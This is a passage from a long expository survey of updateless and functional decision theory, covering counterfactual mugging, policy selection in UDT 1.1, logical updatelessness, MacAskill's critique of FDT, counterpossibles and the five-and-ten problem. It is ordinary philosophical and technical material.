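If the agent's preferences about each world don't depend on what happens in the others, her utility function reduces to a prior probability for each world and a utility for what happens in it. Dai later suggested that these probabilities represent how much the agent cares about each world. He also recommended, as a default, that she consider every mathematical structure, since we can't rule out the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that all of them physically exist. If Tegmark is right, the worlds that her evidence seems to eliminate are real,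 and she has only learned that she isn't in them.

### Why there is no updating step

None of the four steps requires the agent to discard worlds that conflict with X. She uses her observations only to identify which output she is choosing. If a world never runs S on X and contains nothing else that depends on S's answer to X, its history is the same whatever she chooses, so it can't affect which output is best. Ordinary updating would set that world's probability to zero and scale up the rest, which would leave the ranking of her options unchanged.

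Dai illustrates this with an urn that holds five red and five white balls. Someone draws the balls one at a time without replacing them, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. Her score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the colour that comes up, so she does best on average by stating the true proportion of red balls left in the urn. The balls can come out in 10!, or 3,628,800, orders, and each order counts as an equally weighted possible world. The input to S is the list of colours drawn so far.

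Suppose the first ball is red, and the agent must choose S's output for the input "red". Her choice makes no difference in the half of the orders where the first ball is white, because S never receives this input. Of the other 1,814,400 orders, 806,400 (four ninths) have a red ball in second place, so the output with the best average score is 4/9. An agent who updated on the first draw would give the same answer, because four of the nine remaining balls are red.

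### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, described a case where updating does make a difference. An honest predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid the $100 had it landed heads. She first hears of the arrangement when the predictor tells her that the coin has landed heads and asks for the money. (In Nesov's original, she pays on tails. Dai swapped the two sides, and this account follows him.)

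Dai writes the case as a short program that starts the agent with a balance of $100. If the coin lands heads, the program runs S on the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if the answer is "give $100". If the coin lands tails, the program runs the predictor, which forecasts what S would return for the input "heads", and adds $10,000 if the forecast is "give $100". If the predictor never errs, the agent's final balances are these:

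| | Heads | Tails | Expected balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **S("heads") = pay** | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| **S("heads") = refuse** | $100 | $100 | $100 |

UDT and FDT agents both pay. The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. If its forecast is right with probability r whichever way the agent decides, paying is worth $50 + $5,000r and refusing is worth $5,100 − $5,000r, so paying is better whenever r is above 0.505. Lewis's formula for Newcomb's problem gives the same threshold for prizes of $100 and $10,000.

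An agent who updates on the coin landing heads considers only the heads column. She has $100 if she refuses and nothing if she pays, so she refuses whether she follows CDT or EDT. Paying can't cause the coin to have landed tails, and it isn't evidence of tails, since she already knows the coin landed heads.

When the first ball drawn from the urn is white, nothing depends on what the agent would have said after a red one, but when the coin lands tails, the predictor's payment depends on what she would have done after heads.

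Nesov ruled out several easier reasons to pay. The agent had no chance to sign a contract beforehand, and she will never meet the predictor again. He also stipulated that the coin lands the same way in almost all the branches of a many-worlds universe, so she can't justify paying by saying that another version of her is collecting the money. He accepted that paying seems absurd from her position, and asked his readers whether it was still an example of "winning".

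One reader defended paying the $100 by imagining that the coin had landed the other way. The predictor apologises and says you would have received $10,000, but you are someone who would have refused to pay $100. You would then wish you were someone who pays. Other readers replaced the $100 with fifteen people's lives.

### Choosing a whole policy

Dai's original formula selects the best output for each input separately. He had assumed that these outputs would together form the best overall policy, but in 2010 he found an apparent counterexample. Two copies of an agent receive different labels, 1 and 2, and each must answer A or B. Each copy gets $10 if their answers differ and nothing if they match.

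Copy 1 has to choose S's output for the input "1", but whether A or B is better depends on S's output for the input "2", which she isn't choosing. Both answers look worthless if she expects the other copy to give the same answer as she does, and equally good if she thinks the other copy is equally likely to say A or B. Copy 2 faces the same difficulty. If each breaks the tie by choosing the letter that comes first in the alphabet, both say A and get nothing.

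The formula would work if M had the right expectations built in, so that copy 1 expects copy 2 to say B and copy 2 expects copy 1 to say A. But whoever builds M would have to solve the problem first, and could just as easily build in expectations that make the copies fail.

Dai's remedy was to have the agent choose a policy. In this version, UDT 1.1, she compares every mapping from inputs to outputs:

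| Policy | Copy 1 says | Copy 2 says | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | A | A | $0 |
| A for "1", B for "2" | A | B | $20 |
| B for "1", A for "2" | B | A | $20 |
| Always B | B | B | $0 |

As McAllister points out, this calculation doesn't depend on any input. Both copies can therefore do it before looking at their labels. They start from the same information and run the same algorithm, so they break the tie between the two good policies the same way. Each then looks at her label and gives the answer the policy assigns to it.

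So agents who share a decision procedure don't have to act alike. The twins in the prisoner's dilemma both cooperate because they have the same procedure and the same input. The copies here share a procedure and a policy but receive different inputs, and they succeed because they act differently.

Choosing one output at a time can also fail when the agent's answers should match. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes an agent who must press a red or a green button twice. She forgets her first choice before making the second, but is told which try she is on. She gets $10 if she presses green both times, $5 if she presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. Under the original formula, she presses red if she is more than two-thirds confident that her other choice is red, so she may end up with only $5. Under UDT 1.1, she compares whole policies and presses green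 twice.

An agent who chooses a policy and keeps to it whatever she later observes has reminded some readers of a deontologist, who judges acts by whether they follow moral rules.

### Reasons for being updateless

The 2023 forum post *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* examines several possible reasons for someone who isn't already an updateless agent to act like one. These reasons can't assume UDT, since a person who has seen the coin land heads sees paying as a loss. The reasons don't all support the same behaviour.

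One reason is that an agent can benefit from committing in advance. Before she meets any predictor, a follower of CDT or EDT can see that she would benefit from being committed to handing over the $100. She can't foresee every bargain of this kind, so she makes one general commitment to act, from now on, in whatever way she would now want to have committed to. The post calls the resulting agents "Son of CDT" and "Son of EDT".

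These two agents still disagree in some cases, such as when the predictor made the forecast before the agent committed herself. Son of CDT then refuses to pay, because her commitment can't have caused the forecast. Son of EDT may pay, because having made the commitment is evidence about the forecast. Neither commitment helps someone who was, in the post's words, "born into" the problem, meaning that she learns about the coin only after it has landed and has never committed herself to anything.

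The essay *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* (LessWrong is the forum on which Dai and Nesov posted) gives an explanation close to this first reason. It explains the seemingly absurd recommendations as cooperation with one's past self, which it treats as a consideration separate from decision theory. It suggests that people will find the recommendations easier to accept in this form.

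The agent might instead pay because she cares about what happens in the tails world. She might think that this world exists, for instance, and value money there as much as money here. Paying $100 here to secure $10,000 there is then a good bargain by her own standards. This reason doesn't depend on an earlier commitment, so it applies even if she was born into the problem, as long as she thinks a world where the coin landed the other way is likely enough to exist. It doesn't apply to an ordinary follower of CDT, because nothing she does here *causes* anything there.

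She might also suspect that she is a simulation. If the predictor forecasts her choice by running a detailed model of her, whoever sees heads and hears the request may be the model. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance of this, and that she wants the real agent to have money. If she is real, paying loses $100. If she is the model, paying causes the predictor to give the real agent $10,000. The expected gain is ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, the same as the gain from paying in the table above. Even a CDT agent can accept this argument.

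But the argument from simulation has several weaknesses. It requires the predictor to deceive the model about how the coin landed, although the predictor is stipulated to be honest. A crude model might not choose as the agent would. The predictor could also test the agent's reasoning on a model with different goals. If the agent wants paperclips and the model wants staplers, neither has a reason to make sacrifices for the other.

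Finally, someone might adopt UDT because she rejects the alternatives. CDT leads to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, and EDT leads to paying in XOR blackmail. The post's author doesn't think these failures are enough, since an agent who knows that the coin landed heads can reasonably describe refusing as winning. The author gives more weight to a problem that updating agents face when they are uncertain who or where they are. They need a theory of how likely they were to find themselves existing in one situation rather than another. Such theories have strange implications, and some of them, combined with CDT or EDT, lead agents to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. A UDT agent doesn't need to assign a probability to being the simulation, because she chooses for the simulation and the real agent together.

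### How far back the prior should reach

An updateless agent must choose which prior to act on. If she is updateless because of a commitment, the natural choice is what she believed when she made it, which includes everything she had learned by then. The other reasons for being updateless don't specify a time, so she could end up using a prior that includes very little of what she knows.

The earlier the prior a UDT agent uses, the more worlds she has to consider. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a second being, "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Nesov's predictor. Suppose the agent will meet one of the two beings, and p is her prior probability that it will be No-mega. A policy of paying gains her (1 − p) × $4,950 on average, and a policy of refusing gains her p × $10,000. Paying is better only if p is below about 0.33, so if she thinks the two beings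 equally likely, she should refuse. An agent who has met Nesov's predictor and updated on this can ignore No-mega. A UDT agent whose prior predates the meeting can't, because her policy also determines whether No-mega rewards her in worlds where the meeting never took place.

UDT doesn't require the agent to ignore evidence, though. Demski and colleagues show this in a version of counterfactual mugging with stakes of $10 and $100. The coin may be biased, and the predictor lets the agent watch several practice tosses before the toss that counts. How she should use this evidence depends on how the predictor uses it.

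Suppose that on tails the predictor considers only what the agent would have done after the practice tosses she actually saw. She should then use those tosses to estimate the probability h that the deciding toss lands heads. Paying costs her $10 with probability h and gains her $100 with probability 1 − h, so she should pay if h is below 10/11. Suppose instead that the predictor averages over all the practice tosses she might have seen, and gives her the $100 with a probability equal to her overall probability of paying. She should then always pay, because being willing to pay after any one sequence of practice tosses raises her chance of getting $100 in all the tails worlds, including those where she saw a different sequence. If a sequence has probability p, being willing to pay after it gains her $50p on average and costs her at most $10p.

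The agent therefore uses the practice tosses when, and only when, the predictor does. She can treat a branch of possibilities on its own, as if she had updated, if her choice there has a negligible effect on the probability of each branch and on outcomes in the others.

### When the coin is a digit of pi

In a logical version of counterfactual mugging, the predictor uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is even, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, the predictor gives her $10,000, provided she would have paid had it been even. Before anyone computes the digit, even and odd seem equally likely, so committing to pay looks as attractive as it did with the coin.

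A coin that landed heads could have landed tails, but if the trillionth digit of pi is even, it is even in every possible world. Dai's theory doesn't require the agent to ignore what she has worked out mathematically. Once her mathematical intuition has established that the digit is even, it assigns zero probability to any history in which the predictor pays her, so she refuses to pay. She would pay only if she were *logically updateless*, meaning that she chose by the probabilities she assigned to mathematical statements before she knew whether they were true.

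In this case, the reasons for being updateless do not all support paying. An agent who committed herself before she knew the digit has the same reason to pay as she had with the coin. Concern for other worlds gives her no such reason, since there is no possible world in which she gets the money. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* says that it makes no sense to care about impossible worlds, but suggests that there may be a possible world where the predictor bet the other way, asking for money if the digit was odd and paying out if it was even. An agent who cares about that world may have a reason to pay in this one. Even so, the paper concludes that there may be no compelling reason to be updateless about mathematical facts that one has known from the start.

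Logical updatelessness also makes it harder to choose a prior. An agent with limited computing power begins with mathematical beliefs that may be almost arbitrary, because she hasn't yet had time to make them consistent. Demski and colleagues therefore doubt that she should be bound by commitments she would have made at that stage. They would like her to act as if she had updated on her later calculations whenever doing so benefits her, as the agent with the biased coin does, but it isn't yet clear how to define such an agent. In the coin case it is clear what counts as an observation, whereas an agent who thinks for longer changes her beliefs without observing anything new.

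### Where FDT and UDT differ from the older theories

FDT and UDT each differ from CDT in more than one way, so it is hard to tell which difference produces a given result. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates these differences along two axes.

The first axis concerns observations. An *updateful* agent chooses an act in the light of what she has seen. An *updateless* agent chooses a rule for responding to whatever she might see, and does not condition on what she has in fact seen. The second axis concerns how she works out what her choice would lead to. She may treat the choice as evidence, as an event with physical effects, or as a logical fact on which other things depend. MacDermott and colleagues call these approaches evidential, causal and functional. The two axes together give six theories:

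| | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EDT** | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| **CDT** | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| **Updateful FDT** | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| **Updateless EDT** | one box | one box | cooperate |
| **Updateless CDT** | one box | one box | defect |
| **FDT** | one box | one box | cooperate |

Only the updateless agents leave the extra $1,000 behind when they can see the million. They do this because they don't condition on the full box, and FDT's unusual view of causation isn't needed to explain it. An updateless CDT agent takes one box because the rule she follows physically affects the predictor's forecast. For the same reason, she would pay in counterfactual mugging, as would the other two updateless agents. She still defects against her twin, because changing her own rule has no physical effect on her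 twin's. To cooperate, she would need either evidential reasoning or FDT's logical kind of dependence. Being updateless makes no difference here, because neither twin observes anything before she chooses.

Even an agent who chooses a rule will usually choose as an updateful agent does if it still conditions on the box being full, because it then considers only the worlds where the box is full.

Updateless EDT and FDT reach the same verdicts in every case in the table. MacDermott and colleagues think they disagree only in cases such as the smoking lesion, which many philosophers suspect of being badly defined. Updateless EDT also needs only ordinary conditional probabilities, so it avoids FDT's open problem of how to discover logical dependence. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT.

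Dai's own theory is harder to place. He meant it to be updateless and evidential, but MacDermott and colleagues prefer to group it with FDT because he seems to have the same kind of logical dependence in mind. In a comment under the post on motivations, Dai said he didn't mind people calling FDT a version of UDT. But he doesn't endorse FDT, because it relies on counterpossibles, and he thinks conditional probabilities applied to logical facts may be enough instead. The disagreement is about how to calculate M in step 2 of his proposal, since the proposal didn't specify a method.

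### Would an updateless agent keep her own decision theory?

Suppose a CDT agent knows she will face Newcomb's problem next week, and the predictor has not yet examined her. She would turn herself into a one-boxer today if she could, because that would cause the predictor to put the million in the box. So by her own standards she should stop following CDT. Demski and colleagues ask when a UDT agent would not want to abandon UDT in this way. They knew of no earlier published theorem on this, and they only sketch their proofs.

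The proof that an agent using UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to rewrite herself assumes that her situation is *fair*, meaning that her expected utility depends only on how she behaves. A world that punished her for walking east would be fair, since she could walk in another direction. A world that punished her for being written in a particular programming language would not be. For any policy that involves rewriting herself, some other policy produces the same outward behaviour without any rewriting. For instance, a robot could pretend to alter its circuits with a soldering iron and then act as if it had. In a fair world these two policies are equally good. The agent has already compared every policy, so she has nothing to gain by rewriting herself, though she may be indifferent.

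Demski and colleagues don't find this result very satisfying. A UDT 1.1 agent settles every response in one enormous calculation, so she never has to trust a later decision she can't foresee. Real agents can't plan for every possible observation, and have to do some of their thinking later. The original formula, UDT 1.0, is more realistic because the agent works out one response at a time. But an agent stuck with the red button has good reason to change herself, since she would do better under UDT 1.1. The simplest theorem for UDT 1.0 therefore assumes that problems of this kind don't arise. This comes close to assuming that the agent trusts her own decisions, which is what the theorem was supposed to explain.

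In a further theorem, the agent reasons about her own procedure. She knows she will follow UDT 1.0 later, but not what it will lead her to do. The theorem assumes that each self-modification can change only one of her responses, that forcing a response this way is worth exactly as much as choosing it freely, and that her best responses to different observations are compatible. Given these assumptions and one more, she never strictly prefers to modify herself.

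The remaining assumption is that she expects her later choice to turn out at least as well as the best one she could specify now. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They hope to replace the assumption with a more realistic one for agents who can't work out all the consequences of their beliefs.

All three theorems evaluate the agent's options from a fixed prior. They show when an agent who already uses that prior would have no reason to stop using it, but they don't give an agent who has updated and knows that the coin landed heads any reason to return to it.

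## When do two agents count as running the same procedure?

An FDT or UDT agent has to know what else depends on the output of her decision function. When she plays a prisoner's dilemma against her exact copy, she knows that the copy's choice depends on it. People rarely meet exact copies of themselves, so the theories have few uses in ordinary life unless agents who are merely similar can also count as running the same procedure.

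### From exact copies to people who choose alike

In *Operationalizing FDT*, a forum post that tries to make the theory precise, Hebbar (2026) describes a deterministic agent simulated three times in identical circumstances. Each copy can press a green button or do nothing. Every press costs the agent $1, and she gets $1,000 if at least two copies press. An FDT agent presses, because all three copies then press and she ends up with $997. A CDT agent treats the other two copies' choices as fixed and knows that they match each other. If both press, she gets the $1,000 without her own press, and if neither does, her press is not enough. Pressing seems to lose $1 either way, so no copy presses.

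An agent may have trouble recognising a faithful simulation of herself. Soares and Fallenstein ask how a UDT agent could recognise her own algorithm if someone had written it in another programming language or deliberately scrambled the code. On their view, the simulation should still count as running the same procedure, because it would give the same output as she would for every input.

A predictor may have only a rough model of the agent, such as notes on scratch paper. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that errors in the model weaken the dependence but do not remove it, just as a faulty calculator still gives some indication of what a working one would show. The predictor might know only that the agent follows FDT, and work out what an FDT agent does in Newcomb's problem. She reproduces very little of the agent's actual thinking, but if FDT led to a different choice, a predictor who reasoned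 well would have made a different prediction.

People who reason alike are a less clear case. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two species that independently discover and adopt the same decision theory. Their members would share a method but might differ in what they believe, what they want and how often they make mistakes.

Some players merely tend to choose as the agent does. Suppose the other player always cooperates because she once promised her mother that she would. Her choice matches an FDT agent's, but she would have cooperated even if the FDT agent's reasoning had led to defection. The forum post *Logical Correlation* contrasts this kind of opponent, who returns the same outputs as the agent for completely different "reasons", with one who is the agent's twin except for a slightly longer fingernail and so, strictly speaking, runs a different algorithm. It seems right to cooperate with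 the near-twin because of the likeness, but wrong to treat the first opponent as a twin. If so, two agents can run the same procedure without having identical programs, but identical outputs are not enough.

In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems about agents who are part of the world they reason about, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) mention the natural idea that an agent could treat exact copies of herself as fully under her "logical control". This control would drop off sharply for agents less like her. Demski and Garrabrant ask how this would work but do not answer.

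### How much likeness is enough?

The twin prisoner's dilemma shows how little likeness an agent may need. Let r be the probability that the other player's choice comes from the same function as hers. If it doesn't, the other player cooperates with some fixed probability p, whatever the agent does. The expected values are:

- Cooperate: r × $1,000,000 + (1 − r) × p × $1,000,000
- Defect: r × $1,000 + (1 − r) × (p × $1,000,000 + $1,000)

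The expected payoff from cooperating minus that from defecting is r × $1,000,000 − $1,000, so cooperating is better whenever r is above 0.001, whatever p is. If there is a 1% chance that the other player shares her function, cooperating gains her $9,000 on average. This result agrees with Lewis's threshold of 0.5005 for the reliability of a fellow prisoner. If p is one half, the two players choose alike with probability (1 + r)/2, which is 0.5005 when r is 0.001.

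The threshold is so low because the payoffs are lopsided. Soares and Fallenstein use a dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. The other player makes the same choice as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. Cooperating therefore has an expected value of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and defecting has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Defecting would be better if their choices matched less than 75% of the time.

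This opponent's choice always depends on the agent's function, unlike that of an opponent who has an 80% chance of being a copy. A random event determines whether this opponent follows the function or reverses it. The agent's graph therefore needs arrows to his choice from both her function and the random event. Soares and Fallenstein say that drawing such a graph is harder than finding every perfect copy. The task is harder still when the opponent works from an imperfect model of her, or when his algorithm is correlated with hers without referring to it.

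The arithmetic doesn't show what makes r high or low, and neither does how often people choose alike. Two strangers who each cooperate 90% of the time for unrelated reasons will make the same choice 82% of the time, although r is zero. Even a real correlation between their choices wouldn't settle r, since a shared upbringing might produce it without either person's choice depending on the other's reasoning. To estimate r, the agent needs to know what the other player's choice depends on. Her uncertainty about whether the two of them compute the same function also assumes that there is a fact about whether they do.

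### The calculator with the minus sign

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) denies that there is a fact about whether two agents run the same procedure. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. If the sign means the same thing in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, so the two run different algorithms. But people in the foreign country may write a minus sign in front of *positive* numbers, in which case both calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill argues that no deeper fact decides between these descriptions.

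If a physical process runs a particular algorithm only under some interpretation of its symbols, then whether a predictor's simulation runs the agent's algorithm depends on the interpretation. An FDT agent in Newcomb's problem should then take one box on one interpretation and both boxes on another. MacAskill acknowledges that philosophers have tried to say when a physical process performs a given computation. Most of their accounts match physical states with steps of the computation, and there are many ways to do this, so on these accounts a single process runs a great many algorithms at once. Part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's decision algorithm, and she would then have to imagine the economy changing too whenever she imagined choosing differently.

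One commenter replied that the two calculators are *isomorphic*, meaning that each output of one corresponds to exactly one output of the other. A predictor's simulation might print "deux boîtes" where the agent says "two boxes". The agent can still see that "one box" corresponds to "une boîte" and that this pair of outputs is better for her. The commenter added that the problem determines which interpretation is relevant. Two runs of her procedure may differ in speed and power consumption, but neither difference affects how much money is in the box.

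This deals with the calculators fairly well. It helps less with the economy, because a correspondence exists there too, and the agent needs some reason to ignore it. In a long reply to MacAskill, Demski accepted that a successful account must not have this consequence and called it one of the main obstacles to finding one. Demski also argued that we need facts about computation for other purposes. For instance, whether an organism is suffering seems to depend on which computations are going on in it. This argument won't persuade someone who rejects that view of the mind, and even someone who accepts it still lacks a test for which computations are going on in an organism.

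Demski also suggested that logical dependence might be subjective, as many people think probabilities are. Two reasonable agents could then draw different graphs of the same situation. But the right choice under FDT would then depend on one more thing that the facts don't settle, and Demski agreed that more indeterminacy is worse than less.

### Predictors who run no model

Even if there are facts about which function a process computes, many predictors may not compute the agent's function. MacAskill imagines three predictors that don't model the agent's reasoning. One knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Another relies on how the agent has behaved before. A third paints the transparent box green, knowing that green is her favourite colour and that she will struggle not to pick it up.

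An FDT agent would treat these forecasts as merely correlated with her choice and take both boxes. MacAskill concludes that such an agent two-boxes in the vast majority of Newcomb problems, even though the appeal of one-boxing motivated FDT.

Several commenters were happy with this result. They pointed out that if the predictor looks only at nationality, a Scot will get the million whatever she chooses, so she may as well take the $1,000 too. One of them noted that a follower of EDT might agree. If an Englishwoman knows that the predictor never fills the box for the English, taking only that box gives her no evidence that it contains the million.

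The same applies to anything else the agent knows about herself. If she knows everything that the predictor used, she learns nothing more about the box from her choice, and all three theories favour taking both. The theories disagree again only if the predictor relies on something she doesn't know, such as a gene. The case then resembles the smoking lesion, where defenders of FDT think the agent should ignore the correlation anyway. So MacAskill's examples don't show that FDT fails by its own standards, though they show that it supports one-boxing in fewer cases than some of its admirers may have assumed. MacAskill objects that the argument for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor makes the forecast.

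Demski had more sympathy with MacAskill here and thought that existing versions of FDT probably two-box too often. Demski also described an intermediate case. Suppose 10% of Scots, including the agent, read a certain fairy tale as children, and the tale helps explain why she takes both boxes. If she decided differently, the other readers might too. That would slightly change the predictor's statistics about Scots, though perhaps not enough to change the forecast. On this view, even a crude forecast based on nationality can depend a little on the agent's reasoning.

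### Small changes that reverse the advice

There is no sharp line between a predictor and a mere regularity, and MacAskill argues that this makes FDT's recommendations change abruptly and implausibly. Take a physical process S that tends to make people one-box and also tends to put money in the opaque box. If S fills the box directly, as the lesion directly causes cancer, an FDT agent takes both boxes. Now suppose a person looks at S, sees that it will make the agent one-box, and puts the money in. This person is making a prediction, so presumably the FDT agent should now take one box. MacAskill finds it arbitrary that adding the person should matter so much. She might also understand what she is doing only partly, or not at all, which makes it harder to say whether she is making a prediction.

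In a second version, S itself gradually becomes more complicated until it is a predictor. At some point in the series, a tiny physical change must switch the agent from taking two boxes to taking one.

Vaniver, a commenter who had edited Soares and Levinstein's paper, rejected the description of the first version. S helps cause the agent's decision and doesn't depend on it, so someone who merely reads S is not responding to the agent's reasoning. An FDT agent would then take both boxes with or without the extra person. The person's forecast would depend on the agent's function only if the person modeled how the agent decides.

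Vaniver and Demski both answered the second version by saying that small changes often reverse a decision. If a traveller is choosing between two hotels and the cheaper one slowly raises its price, at some point an extra penny will send her to the other.

The hotel example answers only part of the objection. When the traveller switches, the hotels are about equally good, so she loses almost nothing by choosing the wrong one. In MacAskill's series, the forecasts could be 99% accurate throughout. An FDT agent would then calculate that the advantage of taking one box jumps from minus $1,000 to $979,000 at a single step. The agent can avoid this jump if dependence comes in degrees, so that S depends on her function a little at first and more later. The advantage would then rise gradually, and she would switch to taking one box as it passed zero. But this requires a measure of how far one process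 depends on another, and r was supposed to be that measure.

### Supposing that a function returned something else

Even if the agent knows exactly which systems share her function, she still has to work out what would happen if the function returned each possible output. All but one of these suppositions are counterpossibles.

To avoid impossible suppositions, Yudkowsky and Soares considered having the agent imagine that she used a *different* function, rather than that her own function returned something else. She could be someone who decides in another way. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem has forecast the output of her actual function. For the forecast to match her act, she would have to imagine the predictor treating her actual function as if it behaved like the other one, which brings back the impossible supposition.

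The essay *Contaminated Worlds Theory* shows how unclear such suppositions are by listing five ways to understand "6288 + 1048 ≠ 7336":

- The symbols have their usual meaning, in which case subtracting 1048 from both sides shows that 6288 is not equal to itself.
- Addition works normally except for this one pair of numbers.
- The plus sign stands for a different operation, such as subtraction.
- The numeral "1048" refers to some other number.
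- Numerals to the left of the equals sign are in base 10, and those to the right are in base 16.

An agent who imagines FDT leading to two-boxing must similarly decide whether only the output for this one problem changes or the whole method of reasoning does. Her answer affects who else she should count as running the same procedure. If she imagines changing only the output, someone with a slightly different procedure may be unaffected, but if she imagines changing the reasoning behind it, everyone who relies on that reasoning may also choose differently.

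Schwarz raised a more basic objection. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction. If FDT in fact leads to one-boxing, then anyone who supposes that it leads to two-boxing can derive that the second box is empty, that it holds a million, and that it holds a round square. MacAskill adds that if one truth of arithmetic were false, the laws of physics would presumably fail too, because they rely on mathematics. The agent would then have to compare her actual prospects with a world without atoms.

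Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians can reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false without knowing whether that is possible. An FDT agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if her function had a different output, and people seem to manage this well enough. The comparison is imperfect, though. Mathematicians can suppose the conjecture false because they don't know that it is true, but an FDT agent who has followed the argument for one-boxing already knows what her function returns.

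A full version of the theory would need what Yudkowsky and Soares call a *true* operator, which would take a mathematical statement and adjust all of the agent's probabilities to fit the supposition that it is true. They don't know how to define one, which is why their formula starts from a finished graph. They draw the graphs in their examples themselves, so the calculations can't show that the arrows are in the right places.

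MacAskill calls FDT "a promissory note" for this reason. Demski replied that CDT also takes its causal graph as given. Demski also argued that, since physics is mathematics, causal suppositions are really mathematical ones and just as mysterious, but dropped this argument after a commenter objected. The commenter said that physicists can describe a system by rules for how its state changes, and that these rules determine what would happen if the state were suddenly different. CDT still has the advantage of Pearl's account of how to find the arrows in a causal graph.

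*Contaminated Worlds Theory* tentatively suggests a repair based on Schwarz's point. If every statement is provable in an impossible world, then so is 0 = 1. The agent could rule out any world where 0 = 1 is provable, which would leave only worlds in which FDT returns what it really returns. The essay expresses doubt that this will work. The repair also seems to come too late to help the agent, because it separates the possible option from the impossible ones only once there is a fact about which option she will choose, and she was comparing options to settle that.

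In 2026, a writer using the name Bentham's Bulldog argued that suppositions of this kind can *never* be well defined. The reply *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* defends FDT's recommendations but doesn't address this objection.

### The five-and-ten problem

Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT in which the agent searches for proofs instead of using a graph. Like Dai, they treat the environment as a program. The agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, she looks for a proof that the program would produce it if her algorithm returned a certain policy. She adopts the first policy for which she finds such a proof.

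Suppose a blackmailer has read the agent's code and will threaten her only if he is confident she would pay. The outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0 if he leaves her alone, −100 if she pays and −150 if she is threatened and refuses. She first looks for a proof that one of her actions leads to the best outcome, 0. There is no proof that paying does, because he would threaten an agent who pays. There is a proof that refusing does, so she refuses. She doesn't need to be told that the blackmailer's model is a copy of her, because a valid proof must take account of every copy.

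An agent who can prove things about her own behaviour may reach absurd conclusions about the acts she won't perform, because in the logic used for such proofs, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So we may not be able to use such proofs to identify which systems share her procedure, even though they seem to offer a way to do it.

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent who can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants only money. The agent is a program that knows its own code and the code of its very simple world, which pays out whichever bill it takes. It spends a long time searching for a proof that taking the $5 leads to one amount and taking the $10 to a *smaller* amount. If it finds such a proof, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect it never to find one. In fact it always does, if it searches for long enough:

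1. Let Q be the statement "If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0."
2. Suppose that Q is provable. The agent will find the proof, see that $5 is more than $0, and take the $5.
3. Q is then true. The first half holds because the agent takes the $5 and gets $5. The second half holds because the agent doesn't take the $10, so the "if" part is false.
4. The agent can follow steps 2 and 3 for itself. It can therefore prove that if Q is provable, Q is true.
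5. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb states that a system that can prove "if Q is provable, Q is true" can also prove Q.
6. So Q is provable, and the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking the $10 would bring nothing, which is true only because the agent rejects the $10. Further thought doesn't help, because the proof contains no mistake.

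The example is somewhat contrived, since the agent takes the $5 whenever it finds a proof of the right form. Another agent might look at the shortest proofs first, accept any that show what each act leads to, and take the act with the better outcome. It would take the $10 in this simple world, because the genuine proofs are very short. But if the world were harder to predict, the genuine proofs would get longer and the spurious ones hardly would, so in a world that was hard enough to predict, the agent would find a spurious proof first.

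A similar problem arises for agents who use conditional probabilities, since they can't evaluate an act that they are certain they won't perform. A little uncertainty makes the calculation possible, but the answer may still not be sensible. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent who can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray strikes her brain and makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, after which she needs a $1,000 check-up. Suppose she almost always takes the $1. Taking the $100 is then a sign that a ray has struck her, so an EDT agent expects to lose $900 if she takes the $100, and she takes the $1. Her expectation is accurate only because she acts on it. CDT and FDT agents ignore the correlation and take the $100.

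An agent could instead learn what each act leads to by occasionally trying acts at random. This works only if she can't predict when she is about to do it. It can also mislead her, because a random act may have different results from the same act done as a settled policy. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying to be a security guard with an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer couldn't foresee a single random theft, and it might go well for her. But if stealing were her considered choice, the interviewer would foresee it and not hire her.

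The forum post *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* reports the same trouble for agents who use a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes longer. The post compares random trials with a remedy for proof-based agents called the *chicken rule*. Under this rule, if an agent proves that it won't take an action, it immediately takes that action. If its proofs are reliable, it will never find such a proof, so it can't use one to dismiss an option.

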